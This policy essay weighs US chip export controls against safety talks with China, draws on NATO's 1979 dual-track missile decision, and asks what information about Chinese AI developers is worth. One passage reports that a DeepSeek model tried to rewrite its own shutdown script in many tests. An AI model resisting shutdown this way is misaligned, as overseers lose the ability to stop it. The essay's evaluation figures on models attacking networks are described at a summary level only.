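This argument is strongest against talks about limiting frontier AI as a whole and weaker against narrower talks. For example, a warning about an escaped American model would help a Chinese hospital whether or not Chinese companies can buy H200s. Controls also didn't stop the two governments from opening an AI dialogue in 2026, when most of the controls were in force. But neither government has had to give up much in that dialogue yet, so it is weak evidence that controls and serious limits can coexist.

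### Do they bring Beijing to the table?

Supporters of controls can argue the reverse. China has little reason to make concessions for technology it can already buy, so a government that wants concessions should restrict China's access to the technology it needs. If Chen is right that access to technology matters most to Beijing, Washington has a strong bargaining position and has not used it.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that this leverage is smaller than it looks. Beijing kept out 600,000 of these powerful chips to reduce its dependence on American technology, which a government desperate for compute would not have done. China's strategy also may not require the most compute. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's greatest advantage was its factories and varied industries rather than the largest model. Leaders who think this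 way might not concede much in exchange for chips.

That evidence comes from before the November rule, when Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, so China lost less by blocking imports. If Beijing now lets in the chips from Hong Kong, that would suggest that the rule has made American compute more valuable to China and that Washington could ask for more in return.

Leverage also depends on whether Beijing believes Washington would relax the controls after getting what it asked for. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 give Beijing reasons to doubt this. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 and the H200 in return for revenue, without asking for any safety measure, and then put new limits on remote access. Chinese officials could conclude that waiting, or lobbying by American companies, works as well as making concessions, and that any relaxation they gain through concessions might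 not last a year.

### Does selling chips preserve influence?

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The fullest version of this argument is that sales keep China dependent on American chips. If Chinese developers write their software for those chips, switching to Huawei's takes time and money. Sales also help pay for Nvidia's research and take customers away from Chinese rivals. And they let Washington keep the option of cutting off supplies in a crisis, which it loses once China can do without American chips.

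Alexander answers that China would build its own chip industry with or without export controls. A government that regards self-sufficiency as a national priority would use American chips now and keep developing Chinese ones, as he thinks it has done with other technologies. Every chip sold to China is also one that an American company cannot use.

Beijing's decision to block the H200 supports part of each argument. It suggests that Chinese leaders agree with Huang's side that American chips would make China dependent. But it also shows that they can refuse the chips, so Washington cannot create that dependence by itself.

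Another argument for selling chips is that if America's lead grew too large, China might take fright, make chips its top priority and catch up sooner. Modest sales could prevent that. This is plausible if China's leaders mainly want security. But Alexander points out that anyone who wants to keep the lead small for this reason can hardly object that safety rules would shrink it.

### Brundage and Werner's middle path

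In April 2025, during a trade war, Brundage and Werner (2025) proposed what they called a dual-track strategy in *America First Meets Safety First*: competing with China while working to reduce catastrophic risk. They accepted that export controls had slowed China but thought the controls would only postpone the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI, because China had plenty of skilled engineers and the US could not keep it short of computing power forever. They added that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by much less than tenfold, so a lead in chips gives a smaller lead in performance.

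If China will eventually have powerful AI, the United States needs a way to coexist with it. Brundage and Werner proposed reassuring Beijing that America did not intend to use AI to destabilise Communist Party rule, which would make it easier for Chinese leaders to take precautions. Under their proposal, the two countries would develop safeguards against catastrophic harm and verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking compute. The US government would also pay for security work that benefits everyone, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software.

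They feared that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their survival might attack chip supplies, invade Taiwan sooner or build enormous data centres faster than America could. They also thought cooperation might be easier than people expected because Trump likes making deals.

The 2026 dialogue partly supports that last point. But Brundage and Werner do not answer the hardest question, which is when Washington should relax its controls and what it should get in return. A stricter dual-track policy would adjust the controls according to progress in the talks. If controls only postpone Chinese AI, as Brundage and Werner claim, Washington also has a reason to negotiate soon, because the controls will lose bargaining value as China's own chips improve.

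### What to trade, and what to keep

The US could combine controls and talks in at least three ways. The simplest is to keep the controls permanently and never discuss them, which is close to what Bessent has done. The US could also relax particular controls in return for verified safety steps, or sell chips that report their location so that American officials could see if a buyer moved them somewhere prohibited.

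| Design | If China is sincere | If China is instrumental | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent controls, outside the talks | Narrow deals remain possible, larger ones are harder | Protects the American lead | Gives China no reward for restraint |
| Controls traded for verified steps | Could pay for a larger agreement | China may perform cheap steps to get chips | Needs promises that outlast a president |
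| Sales tied to location checks | Builds trade and some transparency | Adds to China's compute | Shows where a chip is, not what it is doing |

Permanent controls are the easiest to run and the hardest for China to exploit. They also let American officials tell their Chinese counterparts that talks about escaped AI models will not turn into a dispute over Nvidia's chip exports. They suit an official who is confident that China is insincere about catastrophic risk, or who expects only narrow agreements.

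Location checks are most useful against smuggling. They do much less to control who uses a chip, since a company in a permitted country could rent its chips to a prohibited customer without moving them. Sales tied only to location would also give China a lot of compute in return for very little safety. The checks are more useful as part of the other two designs. Alexander notes that they could also help monitor a future pause.

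Easing export controls in return for Chinese safety steps works best if Washington offers something it can take back. Suppose the US would gain 10 points if China let monitors into a declared data centre and complied with a limit on training. If the US offered a large shipment of H200s in return, it might lose 15 points if China kept the chips and expelled the monitors, so it should accept that deal only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that China will comply. If it instead let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, it could end the rental at the first serious breach. The loss might then be only 3 points, and the required confidence about 23 per cent. An official who is 40 per cent confident should refuse the first deal and accept the second, as long as she has no doubt that Washington would end the rental after a breach.

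The remote-access rule makes such a deal easier to arrange, because it requires licences for rentals that Washington could previously do little to control. The Commerce Department could license one data centre for a limited time and require the operator to record what its Chinese customers compute. Inspectors could work there without visiting a Chinese military site. The main danger is that a Chinese company might train a valuable model before the licence ended and keep the weights. Washington could reduce this risk by limiting the size of each job and renewing the licence every few months. It should not relax its controls on chipmaking equipment as part of the deal, since a machine installed in a Chinese factory is hard to take back.

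### The rule and the Shenzhen summit

The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, China protested the next day, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury was therefore tightening the controls while its secretary, Bessent, led the AI dialogue.

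The timing of the remote access rule could have been deliberate pressure before the summit, but there were also domestic reasons for it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress. Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the timing was meant to pressure Beijing or to respond to politics in Washington.

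Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to the common understandings the two sides had reached, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also said it hoped to return to resolving differences through consultation and cooperation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had made similar complaints in June about an earlier American move to close loopholes, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Because Beijing complains about every new control, its complaints are weak evidence of how much this one hurt the talks.

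The summit went ahead, and Trump and Xi still discussed guardrails. According to BigGo Finance, they made no breakthrough on chips or on China's supplies of rare earths, the metals that many electronics need. The rule didn't end the talks, but it won no visible concession either. One summit isn't enough evidence to tell whether Beijing would have agreed to define "minimum guardrails" if Washington had waited, or would have promised even less.

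The rule leaves time for a more deliberate attempt. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. At the Miami summit in mid-December, Trump could privately offer Xi a short-term licence for one of these data centres in return for a first exchange of monitors. If Xi refused, Washington would lose nothing by leaving the rule as it is.

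## What does NATO's 1979 missile decision show about arming and negotiating at once?

Washington has so far kept chip controls out of its talks with Beijing. In December 1979, by contrast, NATO announced that it would base new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and, in the same document, supported an American offer to negotiate limits on them with the Soviet Union. Eight years later, Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy all their missiles of that kind. NATO's decision is the best-known example of a dual-track policy, and the allies made it without knowing what Moscow wanted.

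### The SS-20 and the 572 missiles

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing the old nuclear missiles it aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20. The old ones were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and took a long time to prepare for launch. The SS-20 was mobile and accurate, with three warheads. American officials had nothing similar in development and thought their existing weapons were enough to deter an attack, as Bohlen, Burns and colleagues explain in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2012). But West German leaders feared that an American president might not risk American cities to protect theirs.

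The SS-20 missile was poor evidence of Soviet intentions. A State Department analyst thought Soviet planners wanted it as insurance for defending their homeland. A Soviet general later said it let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage", though Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, considers this an exaggeration in hindsight. According to a former Communist Party official cited in Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, a few party secretaries and the defence minister chose the missile without expert advice, under pressure from the designers and factories that would build it.

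In 1978 American officials compared four responses: a modestly reinforced status quo, new missiles alone, arms control alone, and new missiles combined with arms control. They thought the status quo would not satisfy West Germany, that missiles alone could badly damage relations with Moscow, and that the combination had the mildest drawbacks.

On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, 572 in all (NATO 1979). They also supported an American offer to negotiate equal, verifiable limits on such missiles, and said the United States would withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe.

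### What made the policy a hedge

German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision (December 12, 1979)* (1979) summarises the decision as a plan to deploy missiles from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s. The ministers' own text gave no date and promised only to examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations".

On 18 November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel all the new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. This proposal became known as the zero option (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021)).

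NATO also expected the missiles to strengthen deterrence and reassure West Germany if Moscow refused a deal. These benefits made the threat to deploy the missiles more believable, but could have made NATO reluctant to give them up.

Let *v* be the value to NATO of having its new missiles, and *r* the value of getting rid of the Soviet ones. If *v* is negative, NATO would rather not deploy even if talks fail, so its threat to deploy is a bluff. If *v* is greater than *r*, NATO would rather keep its missiles than trade them for the removal of the Soviet ones, so its offer to trade is a bluff. The threat and the offer are both credible only if *v* is between zero and *r*. If *v* is 3 and *r* is 8, for example, NATO would deploy after a Soviet refusal and still gain 5 points by trading the missiles away later.

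The allies disagreed about these values. British diplomats feared that talks would become an excuse not to deploy. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that the American officials who drafted the zero option expected Moscow to refuse it and wanted a propaganda advantage. If so, the treaty was based on an offer that some of its drafters did not mean seriously.

### Why Moscow waited

Formal talks began in November 1981 and went badly for two years. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn, The Hague and other cities. According to Bohlen and colleagues, most analysts concluded that Soviet leaders hoped that public opposition in the five countries due to host the missiles would stop the deployment.

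Waiting could have been reasonable for Moscow. Suppose it valued keeping its SS-20s with no new American missiles at 10, the zero option at 4, and a Europe with both sides' missiles at −4. If *q* is the chance that protests would stop NATO's deployment, waiting was worth 10*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 14*q* − 4, which is more than the zero option when *q* is above 0.57. Signs of division in NATO made *q* look higher, which gave Moscow more reason to hold out.

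The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November 1983, and the West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs on 22 November. Soviet negotiators walked out the next day, and the talks did not resume for 15 months. With these payoffs, Moscow should have accepted the zero option instead of walking out.

### How dangerous was 1983?

From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very poor. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated a move through successive stages of alert.

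In 1990 a presidential advisory board with access to all the American intelligence files concluded that the United States might have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes some of the board's evidence. Warsaw Pact forces flew nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe, chose not to raise the Western alert in response, a decision the board called "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

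In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear use, which would be strange if commanders thought the exercise hid a real attack.

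Miles makes a strong case that the leaders were calm, but an accident was still possible. If Perroots had put American aircraft on alert, Soviet commanders might have thought this confirmed their fears and escalated further.

The new missiles were not the only cause of the tension. The Pershing IIs had not yet reached West Germany during the exercise, and the airliner and Reagan's speeches would have caused tension without them. But once the missiles arrived, they could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes by some estimates. According to a CIA report obtained by the National Security Archive (2025), this gave Moscow an additional incentive to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Burr adds that after the 1979 decision, some people in Moscow felt they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan.

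Even a very small increase in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh the policy's benefits. If the eventual treaty did 100 points of good and a nuclear war would have done 100,000 points of harm, an added risk of one in a thousand would cancel the gain. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so the peaceful outcome does not prove the policy was worth the risk.

The missile dispute also made evidence of Soviet fear harder to accept. When British officials warned Washington about the Soviet reaction, some Americans suspected them of using the scare to delay the deployment. Reagan took the fear more seriously. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that, "without being in any way soft on them", America should tell them it had no intention of attacking.

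### How the zero option became a treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The following January he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages. The Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan expecting Washington to refuse, but Gorbachev took it seriously and used it to commit his own generals to deep cuts. At the Reykjavik summit that October, he largely accepted the zero option and stopped demanding that British and French missiles count.

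But he would agree only if America also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to build defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that this condition was meant to kill SDI.

On 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to negotiate on the missiles separately. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister during the walkout, suggested this, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Washington presented a draft treaty in March, and by July Moscow had accepted on-site inspection in principle, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). In late March Soviet negotiators had proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the United States would accept for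 its own sites.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988 (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). Over the next three years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Each country monitored the other through five types of on-site inspection and its own satellites and other technical means, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The destroyed missiles were only 3 to 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

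### Pressure, Gorbachev or the economy?

The treaty's terms suggest that Western pressure worked, since Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington and accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981. Gorbachev wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". Bohlen and colleagues think he preferred losing all his missiles of this type to living with NATO's. They also point out that the United States later had no comparable weapon to trade for Russia's short-range nuclear arms, and Russia showed little interest in negotiating over them. But both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without such a trade.

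Pressure alone does not explain the timing of the 1987 treaty, because the Soviet Union had walked out of talks over the same missiles in 1983. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had made Moscow more stubborn. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and other former Soviet officials denied that American military power had intimidated them.

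Gorbachev's outlook explains the timing better. He was willing to overrule his armed forces, most clearly over the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. When Washington insisted that the treaty cover the Oka, he agreed without consulting his top military adviser, and the Soviet Union later destroyed 239 of the missiles. Some in the armed forces regarded this as treason.

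Gorbachev's officials were not always as open as he was. In October 1987, a paper for a senior arms-control committee put the Oka missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres and suggested not telling the Americans. Officials can therefore be deceptive even when their leader is sincere, which is one reason to insist on inspections even when the leader seems trustworthy.

Economic strain gave Gorbachev a motive to seek arms cuts. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country had to be free of the arms race to revive. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media links Gorbachev's later military cuts, which Washington did not match, to the weakness of the Soviet economy. But the treaty saved little, since it covered so few weapons and the Oka was expensive to destroy. A weak economy also does not always lead to restraint. In 1983 Moscow increased its purchases of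 military equipment by 5 to 10 per cent at the expense of civilian goods.

The most plausible explanation combines all three. The Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a reason to want calmer relations, his outlook let him make concessions his predecessors had refused, and removing NATO's missiles was something he could get in return. Without those missiles, he might still have cut the SS-20s, but probably not so completely or in exchange for American cuts.

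The case is useful for judging policy under uncertainty because one set of Soviet leaders refused NATO's terms and another accepted them. NATO got the missiles it wanted after the refusal, at some risk of war, and got rid of the Soviet missiles after the terms were accepted.

### Two earlier examples

In the Harmel Report of December 1967, NATO had already committed itself to combining strength with negotiation. The report gave the alliance two tasks, deterring attack and seeking a more stable relationship with the East, and called defence and détente complementary. Governments that cared more about one could support the other without feeling they had lost the argument. NATO ministers cited the report in their 1979 decision.

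The Harmel Report set no deadline and proposed no specific trade. NATO's main proposal in the same spirit was for mutual cuts in conventional forces, and it led to talks that lasted from 1973 to 1989 without producing a treaty. General support for both defence and dialogue can hold an alliance together, but it gives a rival little reason to make a concession now rather than later.

The American missile-defence programme of the late 1960s came closer to a bargaining chip. In 1969 the Senate approved Safeguard, a system to protect American missile bases, by a single vote. The Nixon administration argued that cancelling it would weaken American negotiators. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each side to two missile-defence sites and to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Safeguard was expensive and of doubtful value, so Washington could give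 up most of it fairly easily. Moscow wanted limits because it feared that American technology would improve.

| American programme | Value to Washington of keeping it | Willing to trade it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Fairly low | Yes | Strict limits on both sides in 1972 |
| Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe | Moderate, partly to reassure allies | Yes | Both sides destroyed theirs after 1987 |
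| SDI | Very high, in Reagan's view | No | Moscow stopped insisting on limits in 1987 |

For Reagan, at least, *v* was greater than *r* for SDI. Gorbachev dropped his demand partly because Soviet scientists persuaded him that SDI would not work, so Washington got the missile treaty without giving up SDI.

A bargaining chip can also become something its owner wants to keep. Henry Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles in 1973 partly to have something to trade, but the armed forces came to value them, and NATO chose a ground-launched version in 1979. The 1972 US-Soviet agreements also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding more.

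### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Missiles are much easier to count than AI models. An inspector can watch a crew destroy an SS-20, but nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted every copy of a model. The INF Treaty had a milder version of this problem. Its negotiators limited the missiles, which they could count, but let both countries remove the warheads and guidance equipment before destroying a missile. The United States reportedly planned to reuse Pershing II warheads in bombs.

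Chips and data centres are the closest equivalent in AI, but limiting them would not remove the knowledge or models that laboratories already had.

Reagan could offer to scrap the Pershing IIs because they belonged to his government and no business depended on them. Frontier models belong to private companies that sell them to millions of people, so the economic cost of giving them up could make *v* greater than the value of any Chinese concession. This is another reason for Washington to bargain with things the president already controls, including licences under current chip controls.

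NATO could deploy its missiles in 1983 and still remove them later. If the United States threatened to train a much more capable model unless China accepted inspections, carrying out the threat could endanger Americans, and nobody could undo what the developers had learned. A conditional threat should therefore involve something Washington would be willing to do and able to reverse. For example, Washington could open a military cyber-defence centre, or delay opening one in return for verified limits on similar Chinese systems.

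The most serious difference between the missile case and AI is time. NATO gave Moscow about four years' notice before deploying the missiles, and the treaty took another four. By then the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted an agreement. If AI progress makes a small lead decisive within months, Washington may not be able to wait for a Chinese leadership more willing to deal. But a very short deadline would leave China little time to agree on monitors or overrule its own laboratories. Smaller bargains, with deadlines of a few months and consequences Washington can reverse, fit that pace better than one large ultimatum.

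Allied unity probably matters as much now as it did in 1979. NATO needed five countries to accept the missiles. Today Washington depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and others that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to China. If Beijing expects one of them to abandon the restrictions, or expects American companies to lobby successfully for more sales, it has the same reason to wait that Moscow had before 1983. The United States should therefore agree with its allies in advance on what they will restrict and which Chinese steps would end the restrictions.

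Countries outside a two-party treaty can also put it under strain. The INF Treaty left China free to build the missiles that Washington and Moscow had given up. Both governments had come to resent this by the time the treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States had accused Russia of violating it. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face similar pressure if developers in other countries caught up, so it should include a way to bring them in.

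NATO's pairing of a believable threat with real terms for dropping it still makes sense when the threatened step is reversible. Keeping an offer open after a refusal makes sense too, because the zero option was still available when Gorbachev was ready to accept it. The events of autumn 1983 also give Washington a reason to tell a rival what US forces are doing during a US buildup. By March 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. Washington could likewise notify Beijing before large military exercises that use AI, and ask for the same notice in return.

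## How much is better information about Chinese AI developers worth?

NATO settled its missile policy in 1979 without knowing what Soviet leaders wanted. US officials could try to learn more about China before settling their AI policy, and they can use decision theory to estimate how much that effort is worth. The value of information is how much an official can expect a decision to improve if she learns something before making it.

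In the original payoff table, the hedge scored 75 with a sincere China and 55 with an instrumental one. An official who considers the two equally likely expects 65 from the hedge, and 50 from either racing or the deep agreement. If she could learn the truth first, she would sign the deep agreement with a sincere China (90) and race an instrumental one (60). Her expected score would then be 75, 10 more than with the hedge, so perfect information is worth 10 points, the most any source could be worth.

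Real sources make mistakes, so suppose an assessment is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not China is sincere. If it indicates that China is sincere, her confidence in that rises to 80 per cent, and the deep agreement becomes the best policy, with an expected score of 74 against the hedge's 71. If it indicates the opposite, her confidence falls to 20 per cent and she keeps the hedge, with an expected score of 59. The average is 66.5, so the assessment is worth 1.5 points. An assessment that is right 70 per cent of the time would move her confidence to 70 or 30 per cent. She would hedge in both cases, so it is worth nothing, even though she has learned something about China.

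| How often the assessment is right | Value with the hedge available | Value if she can only race or sign |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 15 |
| 90% | 5 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 25 |

Information is worth much less when the hedge is available, because the hedge does fairly well without it. A worse hedge would make information more valuable. If China could exploit the talks, lowering the hedge's score against an instrumental rival to 30, perfect information would be worth 22.5 points.

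The value of an assessment also depends on the starting estimate. The official who is 40 per cent confident would gain nothing from the 80 per cent assessment, because it would move her to either 73 or 14 per cent, and the hedge is the best option at both.

Weak sources can be useful together. Two assessments that are each right 70 per cent of the time are worthless separately but worth about 1.7 points together at even odds, because her confidence rises to 84 per cent if both point to sincerity. This works only if their errors are independent, so two newspaper articles based on the same Reuters report count as one source.

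### What Chinese developers disclose

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The research groups are mostly at universities, so the increase is weak evidence of what companies do.

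Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year (cited in Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis found a much lower rate among individual models. Of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 31 had published safety results, and only nine had them at or before launch (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The two findings are compatible because a company needed to report results with only one release to count toward Concordia's five. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

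Weak safety practice is not unique to China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. DeepSeek's grade is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, just as xAI's is weak evidence of Washington's.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) draws on conversations around the Shanghai conference in July. It describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several people in those conversations said that American chip controls leave laboratories with less compute for testing. That may be true, but Chinese companies would have reason to say so even if it weren't.

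DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. About a week earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. The 40 per cent figure matters more for a model that anyone can download, because the guardrails don't come with the weights.

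The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models to face stricter review"), explains that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release openly without those guardrails. It then compares the model with its rivals in each risk area:

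- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release them after ordinary safety tests.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best closed ones. They need further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin below its red lines.

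This is more specific than the industry commitments of 2024, but if another company releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model could drop into the lowest tier without being any safer. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, with outside experts when needed, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

Moonshot has taken a step that is easier to measure. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning environments before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the filtered model scored 81 per cent and an unfiltered version 90.5 per cent, so filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, according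 to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

Moonshot gave up some capability, which makes this better evidence than a promise. But it is evidence about one company's attitude to misuse, and a model with less hacking knowledge is not necessarily easier to control. The same gap between preventing misuse and keeping control of models appears across the industry. Concordia AI monitors frontier models, including American ones, and a May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter said that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

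### American tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it the most capable Chinese model the center had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

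The most detailed public results on hacking come from the British and American testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never got as far as running arbitrary code, which the best American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

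The evaluators also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

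American policymakers need to consider Kimi K3's poor safeguards together with its limited ability. A model that refuses nothing is a less urgent problem if it can't do much than if it can break into hospital networks. Kimi K3 was closer to the less capable case, but its successor scored much higher on Moonshot's own test, which suggests that this can change quickly.

Evaluations are less useful for finding out how a Chinese company built its model. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have contributed significantly, given the dates, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. How much Chinese companies rely on distilling American models affects how much an American slowdown would also slow China.

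### What outsiders cannot see

A released model doesn't show whether the company has a stronger one in use internally, how well it isolates that model, or whether a spy could steal the weights. American companies also hold back their strongest models for a time, so comparing released models may overstate or understate the gap between the two countries.

Military use is even harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute's index mentions alleged military ties that Alibaba Cloud and Z.AI deny. Even if outsiders could confirm a contract, they would not know whether the armed forces were using a chatbot for paperwork or training their own frontier model.

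The advice that reaches Xi is probably the most closely guarded information. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by Chinese and American experts and officials and found concern in both countries about AI escaping human control. They acknowledge that their work gives no insight into policymakers' private discussions. Because they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that such concern exists but not how common it is.

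Outsiders may soon have less information about China's best models. Cheung and Wang think China is moving towards a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Keeping a dangerous model off the internet could improve safety, but American evaluators would be unable to download and test it.

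### Which answers would change American policy

A question deserves effort if a plausible answer would change a decision and someone could realistically find it in time. By that standard, counting Chinese safety papers deserves very little effort. This is a judgment, and it would change if the United States were close to signing an agreement to limit frontier AI.

| Rank | Question | Decision it could change | Most promising source |
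|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far behind are China's best models, including unreleased ones? | How long American companies can spend on extra safety work | Model tests, backed by intelligence |
| 2 | Is there a secret military or state frontier project? | Whether a limit on declared projects is worth signing | Intelligence |
| 3 | Would Beijing stop a company that crossed a red line? | How much to rely on Chinese enforcement | Chinese-language sources and official exchanges |
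| 4 | How secure are Chinese laboratories? | How much containment advice to share | Expert dialogues and intelligence |
| 5 | What do China's leaders believe about loss of control? | Whether to pursue a deep agreement | Expert dialogues and intelligence |

The size of the American lead comes first because American companies are already deciding how long to delay, and estimates of the lead differ widely. If they wanted to stay three months ahead, they could delay five months under CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves China about two years behind, in which case the companies could delay 21 months.

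Suppose six months of extra testing would gain 10 points if the American lead is long and lose 20 if it is short. An official who thinks a long lead is 60 per cent likely expects testing to lose 2 points, so she decides against it. If she had a source on the lead that was right 80 per cent of the time, she would go ahead only when it indicated a long lead, and would expect to gain 3.2 points. A moderately good source can change her decision because the choice is close. An equally accurate source on China's sincerity was worth nothing to the official at 40 per cent confidence.

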